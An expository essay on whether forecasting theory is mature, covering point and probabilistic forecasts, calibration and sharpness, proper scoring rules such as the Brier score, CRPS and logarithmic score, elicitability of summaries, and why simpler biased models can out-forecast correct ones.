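# Is forecasting theory mature? Open challenges in data, modelling, reasoning and forecast verification

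## What forecasting theory is and what calling it mature means

A forecast is a statement about a quantity or event that nobody has yet observed, such as tomorrow's rainfall, next quarter's unemployment or the number of loaves a bakery will sell on Saturday. Forecasting theory is the body of results about how to make, combine, evaluate and use forecasts. It draws on statistics, economics, engineering, computer science and psychology. *Forecasting*, by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), is an encyclopedic review with eighty authors, published in a journal in 2022. In it, the applied mathematician Pierre Pinson wrote that forecasting theory "appears mature today" and then described much that it still lacks. Whether the theory can be mature despite these gaps depends on what one expects a mature theory to do.

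### Forecasts and their parts

Suppose the bakery has to decide how much to bake. A single number for sales, say 52 loaves, is a point forecast. A range with a probability attached, such as 40 to 66 loaves with 90% probability, is an interval forecast. A predictive distribution gives a probability to every number of loaves the bakery might sell. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) treats the distribution as the basic object and the other two as summaries of it. The point forecast is usually the distribution's mean or median, and the ends of the interval are two of its quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies.

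The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the outcome. A forecast of Saturday's sales has a horizon of one day if made on Friday and five days if made on Monday, and a method that does well at one horizon may not do well at the other. The loss function assigns a penalty to each error, which determines which summary of the distribution to report. The mean is the best single number if the penalty grows with the square of the error, and the median is best if it grows in proportion to the error. A baker's costs are rarely symmetrical. If an unsold loaf costs the shop 1 euro and a missed sale costs it 3, the shop should bake the quantity that demand has a 3/(3+1), or 75%, chance of not exceeding. Two shops with the same predictive distribution can therefore both be right to bake different quantities if their relative costs differ.

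Forecasters judge a method by its out-of-sample accuracy, meaning its accuracy on data that played no part in building the model. They do this because a flexible enough model can fit every fluctuation in last year's sales, including the random ones, and still be useless for predicting next week's. Their minimum standard is the naive forecast, which assumes that the next value will equal the last one. Beating it is harder than it sounds. In a 2024 competition to forecast the sales of online vendors, which drew more than 250 participants or teams, only a small number did so, according to the practitioners' journal Foresight (2025).

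### What the theory covers

Anne Koehler, who introduces the theory part of Petropoulos and colleagues, separates a forecasting method from a stochastic model. A method is a fixed sequence of steps that turns data into forecasts. Simple exponential smoothing, one of the oldest, has a single step:

new forecast = α × latest observation + (1 − α) × previous forecast,

where α lies between 0 and 1. A stochastic model describes a random process that could have produced the data, and it supplies what the recipe lacks, namely intervals and whole distributions. Several different models lead to the smoothing recipe. Some assume that the random variation keeps a constant size and others do not, so two forecasters can agree on every point forecast and still disagree about how sure to be.

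Forecasting theory is distinct from theories of the things being forecast, such as bread, weather or the economy. Edmond Halley's comet predictions of the early 1700s were accurate because the theory of gravitation was accurate, and forecasting theory in the present sense would have added little. A modern weather service needs both physics, to simulate the atmosphere, and forecasting theory, to check that its probabilities are calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that it rains about 30% of the time when the service announces a 30% chance.

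General methods for extrapolating and for expressing uncertainty matter even more in social and economic forecasting, where less is known about the subject. Makridakis and colleagues give three reasons: there is usually little theory of the underlying mechanism; much of the abundant data does not concern the target (share prices are available daily, unlike figures for spending on goods and services); and the forecast itself can change the outcome. Arguments over whether forecasting theory is mature are mostly about such settings.

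### Pinson's argument

Pinson argues that forecasting theory appears mature, but does not use "mature" to mean finished. The argument is that researchers have done dedicated work where several disciplines meet, much of it to meet the needs of particular applications, including economics, meteorology and management science. Their results cover data, modelling and reasoning, and forecast verification, which means judging forecasts by comparing them with outcomes.

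It is easy to accept that forecasting theory grew out of applications and covers a lot of ground, but neither premise establishes that the theory is right. The review supports the claim of coverage with nearly ninety pages on theory, from transforming raw data to testing whether one forecaster really outperforms another. Work driven by applications has had to deal with real data, which counts somewhat in its favour. But it can also produce separate methods for separate problems, such as electricity load and spare parts, without an explanation of why each works where it does.

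The list of open challenges is long for a mature theory. Forecasters still have to find the right trade-off between data-driven methods and expert judgement for each problem, and Pinson wants them to work with probabilities routinely. They need to model forecasting and decision making as one system, because acting on a forecast can change the outcome it predicted. Growing volumes of data require high-dimensional models and online learning, in which a model updates as observations arrive. Because separate and sometimes rival owners hold the data, forecasters also need ways to learn without pooling it, and perhaps ways to pay contributors. Pinson returned to data sharing in a keynote at the 45th International Symposium on Forecasting. Models must capture causes as well as correlations if they are to work under new conditions. The pressing problems in verification are how to evaluate joint forecasts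 of several quantities and forecasts of extreme events. Pinson also asks for frameworks that would show one forecast to be fundamentally better than another for a whole class of decisions, and for closer study of how people perceive forecasts and act on them. The question of what makes a good forecast, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy theorised about in 1993, also remains open.

The last item, the lack of a settled goal, is a problem for forecasting theory only if results that people rely on depend on which goal is chosen. Statisticians still disagree about what a probability is, and few people would call statistics immature for that reason. In forecasting, though, the choice of goal sometimes does affect such results. For example, the bakery's best point forecast changed when its costs changed.

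### What each discipline brought

Statistics came first. In 1847 Buys-Ballot split a series into a trend and a repeating seasonal pattern, a step that many methods still begin with. Most of the classical methods date from a short period after the Second World War. *The Future of Forecasting* (Gardner and Makridakis, 1988) names Brown (1959 and 1963), Kalman (1960), Klein (1962), and Box and Jenkins (1970) as their founders. "Statistics" is a loose label for this group, since Kalman's paper appeared in an engineering journal, Klein wrote on econometrics, and Brown developed exponential smoothing to predict demand with mechanical calculators for thousands of items in navy warehouses. Box and Jenkins gave the field ARIMA models, in which each value depends on earlier values and earlier errors.

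Statisticians also built the tools for judging forecasts. Petropoulos and colleagues trace the most widely used notion of calibration to Dawid in 1984, and the modern testing of forecasts to Diebold and Mariano in 1995. The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether two forecasters are equally accurate on average. Its hypothesis is E[L(e₁) − L(e₂)] = 0, where e₁ and e₂ are the forecasters' errors and L is a loss function that the user can choose to suit the case.

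Computer science contributed learning at scale. Statisticians had traditionally fitted one model to one series, whereas a machine-learning model can train on thousands of series together. In the M4 competition of 2018, which had 100,000 series, machine-learning methods that took each series on its own did poorly against simple statistical benchmarks, while the two best entries both learned across series. Time series foundation models extend this approach. Developers train these large models once on many series, and users then apply them to new ones without refitting. A newsletter of the field's learned society, the International Institute of Forecasters (2026), now describes many open-source forecasting libraries as mature, though that is a claim about software.

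Computer scientists also brought their habit of measuring progress by benchmarks, which some researchers now criticise. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) criticises long-horizon research for equating progress with lower average error on fixed data sets at fixed horizons, typically 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. According to *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), such comparisons also mislead because they overlook design differences between the competing models. If these critics are right, a run of published improvements is weak evidence that researchers understand forecasting better.

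Forecasting was slow to draw on psychology. In 1988 Gardner and Makridakis described psychological research on judgement as something forecasters had yet to exploit, but by 2006 Lawrence and colleagues had more than 200 studies to review. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, summarises findings that people set their intervals too narrow, flatten trends and see patterns in noise, but also notice disruptions that a model has no information about.

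Forecasting theory combines different kinds of claims that cannot be derived from one another. A theorem about ARIMA models shows which forecast is best if the data come from a particular process, a competition result records what worked on certain series, and a finding from psychology describes how people err. Armstrong and Fildes (2006) recall in *Making Progress in Forecasting* that the founders of the International Institute of Forecasters hoped in 1981 "to unify the field". Fildes, one of those founders, now describes it in *Superforecasters of Tomorrow* as a "broad methodological church with mixed parentage" and credits two journals with having in effect defined the discipline.

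The parts do share a method of evaluation. Forecasters can score any forecast, whether a person or a model made it, by measuring its error on held-back data under a stated loss function and comparing that error with the naive forecast's. Forecast combination, which averages or weights several forecasts into one, can likewise use the output of a regression, a neural network and a sales manager. It seems fairer to describe forecasting theory as several theories with a common subject and a common test than as one theory. The common test took time to spread. Armstrong and Fildes report that few forecasting studies in statistical journals had cited the early competitions.

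### Earlier verdicts and dissent

Before Pinson called forecasting mature, Makridakis (1986) wrote in *The art and science of forecasting* that the field was "entering into a stage of maturity". Both judgements came from people central to the field. Makridakis was editing the International Journal of Forecasting at the time, and Pinson became its editor in 2019, according to *Pierre Pinson*, a short online profile from Literal.

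Makridakis was less comfortable two years after the first of them, when he and Gardner listed five expectations drawn from theory that had run into contrary or disputed evidence. They judged that such conflicts were holding forecasting back as a science. Empiricists blamed unrealistic assumptions, while theorists blamed badly designed studies. Gardner and Makridakis asked for a comprehensive theoretical basis for choosing a method. They also complained that the same model could give vastly different results when different programmers wrote the code. Open-source libraries have partly solved the coding problem, but it is harder to say that forecasters now have the theoretical basis for choosing a method.

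Forecasting has a means of settling such disputes. *The Impact of Empirical Accuracy Studies On Time Series Analysis and Forecasting* (Fildes and Makridakis, 1995) points out that forecasting is unusual among the social sciences in allowing objective, replicable and controlled experiments on real data. *25 years of time series forecasting* (De Gooijer and Hyndman, 2006) found enormous progress and many topics that needed further development. This conclusion is close to Pinson's, though it doesn't use the word "mature".

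In 2020, Makridakis and colleagues sorted the field's knowledge into what forecasters know, what they are unsure of and what they do not know. Forecasters know that the model that best fits the past is often not the best predictor, that no single model is best everywhere, and that combining forecasts usually helps. Makridakis and colleagues also listed as known that machine learning did badly on individual or mixed series and well on large collections of similar ones, but foundation models have since put this in question. Forecasters are unsure about recessions and other unstable conditions, when people outperform models, and when explanatory variables such as temperature or price are worth including. The unknowns include rare events of extreme size, causation, and how to tell a forecaster's skill from luck.

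The division covers only social settings, and much of what it classes as knowledge consists of warnings against trusting fit or looking for a single best method. But accuracy has also improved. The same three authors ran the best available method from each major competition on the data from the others. On the M4 series, the best method of 1982 scored 1.41 on a scaled error measure and the runner-up of 2018 scored 1.17, compared with 1.70 for the naive forecast. On average percentage error, the improvement over the 1982 method is proportionally smaller, from 15.2 to 14.3. How much forecasting has improved in 36 years therefore depends on the choice of error measure, and the three authors concede that forecasters still do not agree on which to use.

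The most pessimistic recent judgements are about forecasting practice. Looking back over twenty years in Foresight, Paul Goodwin finds it hard to say whether company forecasts have become more accurate; an often gloomy survey of sales forecasting was based on 86 replies to 480 questionnaires. He does conclude that managers still override statistical forecasts too often, that point forecasts still predominate, and that firms make little use of the significant advances in technique. *A snapshot of Central Bank (two-year) forecasting* (Goodhart and Pradhan, 2025) calls central banks' forecasts between 2001 and 2023 "patently inaccurate". Neither criticism is direct evidence against the theory, and Goodwin even assumes that researchers have produced something worth adopting.

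### Four things "mature" could mean

People who disagree about whether forecasting theory is mature often accept the same facts but apply different tests of maturity. Four of these tests are worth distinguishing.

A theory can be mature in the way a branch of mathematics is, with agreed definitions and proved results about them. Forecasting theory comes closest to this when forecasting a single quantity, where a predictive distribution and its calibration have exact definitions. When several quantities are forecast together, calibration can be defined in more than one way, because there is no unique way to rank outcomes in more than one dimension.

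A mature theory should also correctly predict which methods will work, and proofs do not guarantee this. One theorem holds that, given the correct model and a future that resembles the past, no average of rival forecasts should beat the model's own. Averages kept winning the forecasting competitions, but this did not refute the theorem, because nobody ever had the correct model. The textbook advice in *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) is therefore to combine forecasts and stop looking for a single optimal model. Fildes doubts that any method, including large language models, will ever be best in general, because each problem has its own features.

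A weaker standard of maturity would require only that forecasters know where their results stop holding. Makridakis and colleagues report that, on older competition data, 95% prediction intervals from standard models contained as few as 76.8% of outcomes. They think this is mainly because the calculation assumes that the fitted model is true. Conformal prediction, a newer method, uses past errors to set intervals without assuming a particular distribution. However, its standard guarantee requires that the order of the data carry no information, and in a time series the order usually matters. Stephan Kolassa, in Foresight (2026), urges users to check such conditions before relying on the guarantee.

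*Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) argues that a mathematical treatment must assume stationarity, meaning that the statistical behaviour of the process stays the same over time. But a forecaster who knows that a result depends on this assumption may still not know whether it will hold next year. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) therefore proposes testing models under specified failure conditions instead of on average performance.

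Last, a mature theory might be one that gives usable guidance for decisions. The bakery could get an exact answer because it knew its costs and trusted its predictive distribution. Most organisations have neither. Petropoulos and colleagues reproduce an example in which the manufacturer Newell Rubbermaid measured accuracy at each step of its forecasting. The naive forecast was 60% accurate and the statistical forecast 65%, but accuracy fell to 62% after managers reviewed and adjusted the statistical forecast. The comparison gave the firm good reason to question the review, but the firm could not tell from it how much the three-point drop cost in lost sales or surplus stock.

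## How to score a forecast of one quantity

The case for maturity is strongest when the forecast is a predictive distribution for a single number, such as tomorrow's highest temperature. Florian Ziel, who wrote the part of Petropoulos and colleagues on evaluating such forecasts, describes the one-variable theory as "pretty much settled". These forecasts are hard to score because the forecaster supplies a whole distribution but only one temperature occurs. Similarly, a dry day does not show that a 30% chance of rain was wrong. Forecasters therefore have to judge many forecasts together, using a scoring rule that nobody can exploit by misreporting what they believe.

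### Calibration and sharpness

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives the standard account of what to look for in a forecast. Calibration is agreement between the forecast distributions and the outcomes, so assessing it requires both. Sharpness is how concentrated the distributions are, which can be measured before the outcome is known. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Forecasts that are always either 0% or 100% are as sharp as possible but may often be wrong. Gneiting and colleagues propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means preferring the narrowest distributions among those that agree with the outcomes.

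The usual check of calibration uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to values up to and including the one that occurred. If a forecaster gave 80% probability to a high of 24 degrees or less, and the high was 24, the PIT value is 0.8. When the forecast distributions are right, a tenth of outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% quantile, another tenth between the 10% and 20% quantiles, and so on, so a histogram of many PIT values should be flat.

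If the histogram isn't flat, its shape helps to diagnose the fault. A U shape means too many outcomes landed in the tails, so the distributions were too narrow. A hump in the middle means they were too wide. A slope indicates bias. If the values pile up near 1, the outcomes were mostly higher than forecast. Counts, such as loaves sold, need a randomised version of the PIT because their cumulative distributions rise in jumps. With few forecasts, a histogram with many bars can look uneven even for a perfect forecaster.

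A flat histogram does not prove that a forecaster is good. Gneiting and colleagues showed this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round they drew a number μ, representing the current state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and issued the correct distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always issued the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. An "unfocused" forecaster averaged the correct distribution with a copy of it shifted one unit up or down at random. A fourth forecaster, which they took from the meteorologist Hamill, picked at random among a distribution that was too high, one that was too low and one that was too wide.

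All four forecasters had essentially flat histograms, and their 90% intervals contained between 89.5% and 90.7% of outcomes. But they differed in sharpness, with those intervals averaging 3.29 wide for the ideal forecaster, 3.62 for Hamill's, 3.68 for the unfocused and 4.65 for the climatological one.

Gneiting and colleagues also compared methods for forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, using 5,136 forecasts from 2003. They turned the naive forecast, which repeats the latest observation, into a distribution by adding its 19 most recent errors to that observation. The resulting 50% and 90% intervals contained 50.9% and 89.2% of outcomes, compared with 51.2% and 88.4% for a much more elaborate method that combined meteorological and statistical expertise. Coverage alone gave no reason to prefer the elaborate method. This sort of calibration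 is easy to achieve, and some strategies do so with no knowledge of the process being forecast.

There is more than one kind of calibration, even for a single quantity. A flat PIT histogram corresponds to what Gneiting and colleagues call probabilistic calibration. Marginal calibration requires the average of the forecast distributions to match the overall distribution of outcomes, and exceedance calibration is a comparable requirement at fixed thresholds. A forecaster can meet any combination of these requirements without meeting the others. In the simulation, the climatological forecaster had marginal calibration, but the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster did not.

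The sharpness principle was largely a conjecture in 2007, when Gneiting and colleagues hoped that maximising sharpness subject to calibration would lead to the ideal forecast. They proved a weak version for forecasters who issue the same distribution every time. If that distribution is probabilistically calibrated, its variance is at least as large as the average variance of the ideal forecasts. But they also constructed forecasts that varied between occasions and were probabilistically calibrated, yet sharper than the ideal ones. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) reports that it is difficult to find natural examples in which the strong form of the principle holds under probabilistic calibration. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) proves the principle for forecasts that vary, but under a more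 demanding condition called autocalibration. This requires that, over all the occasions on which a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution, which a PIT histogram is not enough to check. Among autocalibrated forecasts, minimising expected loss is equivalent to maximising sharpness.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number, treated here as a penalty, so lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters who report what they believe can't expect a better score from any other report, and strictly proper if they expect every other report to score worse.

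The Brier score for an event is (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability is p. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the reported probability q, and the squared term is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The proof assumes p is fixed, so it does not cover cases where the forecast changes the chance of the event.

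If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, the expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 for reporting 1, so exaggerating raises the expected penalty. With absolute error, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but still 0.30 for reporting 1. Any forecaster who thinks rain more likely than not therefore minimises the expected absolute error by claiming to be sure of it. This can do harm even when no one intends to deceive, because a developer who selects models by absolute error will tend to select overconfident ones.

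For a single event, this penalty is equivalent to the linear score, which credits the forecaster with the probability given to whatever happened. Petropoulos and colleagues note that the linear score is still commonly used although it is improper. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) show that it can rank the worse forecaster first. They simulated the lifetimes of 10,000 products, each the sum of three random parts. Two invented forecasters, Hannah and Penny, know the first two parts. Hannah uses the correct distribution for the third, whereas Penny assumes its mean is half the true mean. The linear score, where lower is better here, gives Penny −0.67 and Hannah −0.50. The strictly proper scores that Taggart and colleagues tried rank Hannah first.

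Mathematicians also know the general form of every proper score, subject to mild conditions. It can be seen by plotting the lowest penalty a forecaster can expect against the belief p. For the Brier score, this curve is the arch p(1 − p). The tangent to the arch at q has height (1 − q)² at p = 1 and q² at p = 0, which are the two Brier penalties for reporting q. A forecaster who believes p but reports q therefore expects a penalty equal to the tangent's height at p. The tangent lies above the arch except where they touch, so the best report is q = p. The same construction on any other arch gives another strictly proper score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general theorem from McCarthy, who characterised the proper scores for finitely many outcomes in 1956, to the 2007 version of Gneiting and Raftery's paper, which covers general outcome spaces.

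### The logarithmic score and the CRPS

For a quantity on a continuous scale, forecasters mostly choose between two strictly proper scores, the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

LogS(F, x) = −ln f(x)

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz

Here x is the outcome, f is the forecast's probability density, F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 if x ≤ z and 0 otherwise. At each threshold z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the event x ≤ z. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds, so it is also proper.

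The CRPS can also be written as E|X − x| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the second corrects for the forecast's spread. A point forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error. Users can therefore compare a point forecast with a full distribution in the same unit, such as degrees or loaves. The formula is also convenient when the forecast consists of simulated values, as in much of meteorology. Developers now use the CRPS to train models as well as to judge them, and *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) cites several recent data-driven models of the atmosphere as examples.

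Both scores distinguish the four forecasters, which the PIT histogram could not do. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the average CRPS was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's, 0.63 for the unfocused and 0.78 for the climatological one, and the logarithmic score ranked them in the same order.

The logarithmic score and the CRPS can rank imperfect forecasts differently, because the logarithmic score depends only on the density at the outcome, while the CRPS also depends on how far away the rest of the probability lies. Scores also differ in how heavily they penalise surprises. If it rains after a forecaster gave rain a 1% chance, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. After a 0.1% chance the penalties are 0.998 and 6.9, and after a 0% chance they are 1 and infinity. One outlier can therefore decide a comparison under the logarithmic score. According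 to *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025), some researchers see advantages in the CRPS because it is less sensitive to outliers and gives more credit for probability placed near the outcome. A user who could be ruined by a confident but wrong forecast might prefer the logarithmic score's harsher penalty.

The CRPS and the logarithmic score rank two more of the forecasters invented by Taggart and colleagues in opposite orders. Muli knows only the first part of each product's lifetime but uses the correct distribution for the rest. Omar knows the first two parts but assumes that the remaining part is, on average, three times its true length. The CRPS favours Muli (0.95 against Omar's 1.00), while the logarithmic score favours Omar (1.43 against Muli's 1.86). Because Omar has better information, he typically puts more density at the moment of failure, but he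 also gives a lot of probability to dates that are far too late.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) states that the true distribution has the best expected value under every proper score, but the ranking of imperfect forecasts generally depends on the score. Since every forecast is imperfect in practice, users can learn from the theory which scores encourage truthful reports, but they still have to choose among them.

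### Which summaries a score can reward

Many users want a single number rather than a full distribution. A summary of a distribution is elicitable if there is a loss function for which the expected loss is lowest only when the forecaster reports that summary. Squared error elicits the mean, absolute error elicits the median, and the bakery's unequal costs elicit the 75% quantile.

Absolute error and squared error can favour very different forecasts when demand is intermittent. Suppose monthly demand for a spare part is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. Forecasting 0 has an expected absolute error of 0.4 × 10 = 4, while forecasting the mean, which is 4, has an expected absolute error of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8. The expected squared error is 40 for a forecast of 0 and 24 for a forecast of 4. A warehouse that judged its forecasters by absolute error would encourage them to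 forecast no demand for a part that sells 4 units a month on average.

Surveys collected in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) show that businesses have also relied heavily on the absolute percentage error. This measure is undefined when the outcome is zero, and it favours low forecasts because it divides each error by the outcome. If demand is 5 with probability 0.4 and 10 with probability 0.6, the median is 10 and the mean is 8, but a forecast of 5 has the lowest expected absolute percentage error, at 30%, compared with 40% for a forecast of 10.

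An organisation should therefore decide which summary it wants before it chooses an error measure. Stephan Kolassa, writing in Petropoulos and colleagues, concludes that it usually makes no sense to evaluate one point forecast by several measures, since no single number can be best for all of them. In the same review, Anastasios Panagiotelis recommends comparing methods with a diverse set of error metrics. These recommendations are compatible if each method supplies a separate point forecast for each measure. Still, forecasters evidently agree more on the theory than on the advice they draw from it.

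Some common summaries of a distribution are not elicitable, meaning that no suitable loss function exists for them. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable summary, any mixture of them must have that value too. Variance fails this test because a distribution that always gives 0 and one that always gives 10 both have zero variance, but an even mixture of them has a variance of 25. Expected shortfall, a measure of financial risk that averages the losses in the worst cases, also fails.

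The mode, or most likely value, passes the test but is still not elicitable for continuous quantities. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) proves this even for continuous densities with a single peak. The proof starts with a flat distribution over an interval and two points inside it. One series of single-peaked densities approaches the flat distribution with the peak always at the first point, and another approaches it with the peak always at the second. Under a valid score, reporting the first point would have to score better on average throughout the first series, and reporting the second point throughout the second series, so the two reports must score equally well under the flat distribution. Repeating the argument over every interval shows that the score cannot depend on the report at all.

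This matters in practice because the Bank of England's inflation report gave a modal forecast alongside the mean and median. Some quantities can be elicited indirectly. The variance, for example, can be recovered from the mean and the mean of the squares, both of which are elicitable. But Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved that the mode cannot be recovered in a similar way from a small number of well-behaved summaries. For counts, however, a score that penalises every wrong answer equally does elicit the mode.

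Intervals raise the same problem. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, compare three kinds. An equal-tailed 90% interval leaves 5% of the probability on each side. It is elicitable, most commonly through the Winkler score. This penalty is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval, where α is the probability left outside. If the bakery's 90% interval is 40 to 66 loaves and demand is 50, the penalty is 26. If demand is 70, it is 26 + 20 × 4 = 106. An interval of fixed length, placed to contain as much probability as possible, is also elicitable, by counting how often outcomes fall inside or outside it.

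The shortest interval with a given coverage is not elicitable in many realistic settings. For counts, Brehmer and Gneiting's proof applies if, for some count of at least 1, the possible distributions include every single-peaked distribution that peaks there. For continuous quantities, the possible distributions must include one with stretches of zero probability next to its shortest interval, as well as shifted and rescaled copies of that distribution and mixtures of them. The proof does not cover densities that are positive everywhere, such as mixtures of normal distributions, and whether the shortest interval is elicitable for these was still an open question in 2020.

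The usual check of coverage can also fail for counts. Suppose a shop sells 0, 1, 2 or 3 items with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The intervals from 1 to 2 and from 0 to 3 are both correct equal-tailed 80% intervals, and both have an expected Winkler score of 3, but they contain 80% and 100% of outcomes. A test for 80% coverage could therefore reject a perfect forecaster, while comparing forecasts by score remains valid.

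### Recent challenges

Work since the review has questioned parts of this account without overturning its theorems. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) show that many proper scores, including the logarithmic score and the CRPS, penalise over- and underestimates of a parameter unequally. Suppose the truth is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the forecaster has the mean right. Doubling the forecast standard deviation adds 0.32 to the expected logarithmic score, and halving it adds 0.81. The expected CRPS rises by 0.09 and 0.05 respectively, so it penalises the forecast that is too wide more heavily.

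Buchweitz and colleagues conclude that hedging is possible when the distribution shifts. This is compatible with propriety, which guarantees only that forecasters expect their best score when they report their actual belief. But it makes the choice between proper scores matter more, because models trained with different scores may err in different directions once conditions change.

Taggart and colleagues extend the established theory to outcomes that forecasters observe only in part. For example, if a flood model runs for 168 hours and the river has not passed the flood level by then, the model shows only that the flood, if it comes, will come later. The CRPS stays valid if its integral stops at 168 hours, and the logarithmic score can be adapted in a similar way. Quantiles remain elicitable up to the horizon, but the extension includes a new impossibility result, which is that the mean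 is not elicitable. Two distributions can agree about the first 168 hours and have different means because they differ about later times, and no score based on the first 168 hours can distinguish them. Forecasters who issue the average arrival time from a set of simulations therefore have no sound way to score it.

A more radical objection is that a probability cannot express ignorance. Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, compares a statistician who, after a hundred tosses of a coin, gives heads a 50% chance with a pundit who gives 50:50 odds on a match between two obscure teams. The probabilities are the same, but only the statistician has evidence for them. Lawson proposes possibilistic forecasts, which give each outcome a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, and ignorance is 1 minus the largest of them.

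Lawson's example is a severe-storm outlook with six risk categories, from none to high, whose possibilities are 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The largest is 0.6, so ignorance is 0.4. Rescaling the possibilities to add up to 1 would give the most plausible category a probability of 0.44. Lawson instead reserves 0.4 for an extra outcome called "unsure" and divides the remaining 0.6 in proportion to the possibilities, which gives that category 0.27. If that category occurs, the logarithmic penalty is 1.91 bits, compared with 1.17 bits under rescaling alone.

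Lawson regards the difference as a penalty that rescaling hides, but this penalty gives forecasters a reason to admit no ignorance. "Unsure" can never be the observed outcome, so admitting ignorance of 0.4 multiplies the probability of every real category by 0.6 and adds 0.74 bits to the penalty whichever one occurs. Lawson also offers a scorecard of five numbers, including measures of how much support the observed category had and how spread out the forecast was. He calls it "constructive rather than axiomatic" and does not prove that truthful reporting is the best strategy under it. His demonstrations use invented forecasts. A defender of probability could add that probability theory already distinguishes the statistician from the pundit, because one more toss should barely change the statistician's forecast, while the result of one match should change the pundit's a good deal.

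Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) treat the reporting of ignorance more rigorously in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. They study forecasts that consist of a set of probabilities, such as a chance of rain between 60% and 80%. A forecaster with such a belief has a range of expected scores for every possible report, and often cannot say which report is better. The paper recovers earlier impossibility results, which show that no fixed score based only on the report and the outcome can be strictly proper for such forecasts.

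One way to score a forecast given as a range involves the decision maker who will act on it. The decision maker needs a rule for resolving the range, such as averaging it or preparing for the worst case. A forecaster who knew the rule could tailor the report to it, so the decision maker reveals only how likely each rule is, then draws one at random to compute the score. This score is strictly proper, but computing it requires first specifying how the decision maker might use the forecast.

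## Whether theory predicts which models forecast best

A proper score can show which of two forecasters did better, but only after the outcomes are in. Someone who has to choose a model needs to know in advance which kinds of model do well on which kinds of data. By the 1980s forecasters thought they knew a good deal about this. Gardner and Makridakis listed five expectations that the theoretical work of the previous decades had raised:

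1. A model that fits past data better should forecast better.
2. A model chosen for its forecasts one step ahead should do just as well further ahead.
3. Models whose parameters adapt as data arrive should beat models with fixed parameters.
4. More complex models should be more accurate.
5. Econometric models, which use explanatory variables such as prices and incomes, should beat models that extrapolate a series from its own past.

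By 1988 most of the evidence was against the first four. Studies found no close correlation between how well a model fit past data and how well it forecast. Accuracy one step ahead also had little to do with accuracy at longer horizons, since a small fault in a model can cause much larger errors further ahead. If a model overestimates the bakery's weekly growth by half a loaf, next week's forecast is half a loaf too high, but the forecast for twelve weeks ahead is six loaves too high.

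Adaptive parameters did no better than fixed ones and may have done worse. Adaptive exponential smoothing raises the smoothing parameter α after large errors to catch up faster with a real change, but it also raises α after a random spike. Simple methods also performed about as well as much more sophisticated ones. Only the evidence on econometric models was seriously disputed. In a 1984 review, Armstrong found them no better than extrapolation in the short term. Fildes objected a year later that Armstrong had relied on studies that did not follow good modelling practice.

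### Why a false model can forecast better

Suppose the bakery sells 50 loaves on an average Tuesday and 52 on an average Wednesday, and daily sales vary around these averages with a variance of 36. The baker knows none of this and has four weeks of records. One model gives each day its own average. It is correct, but each average rests on four observations and so has a variance of 36/4 = 9. A cruder model ignores the day and averages all eight observations. It is off by one loaf on both days, since it is centred on 51, but its variance is only 36/8 = 4.5. The expected squared error of a forecast is

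noise + bias² + variance,

which comes to 36 + 0 + 9 = 45 for the correct model and 36 + 1 + 4.5 = 41.5 for the crude one.

With fewer than 18 weeks of records, the false model forecasts more accurately than the correct one, although the correct one always fits the records at least as well. The two are equally accurate at 18 weeks, and the correct model is more accurate with longer records. A model overfits when it has so many parameters for so little data that it mostly reproduces noise.

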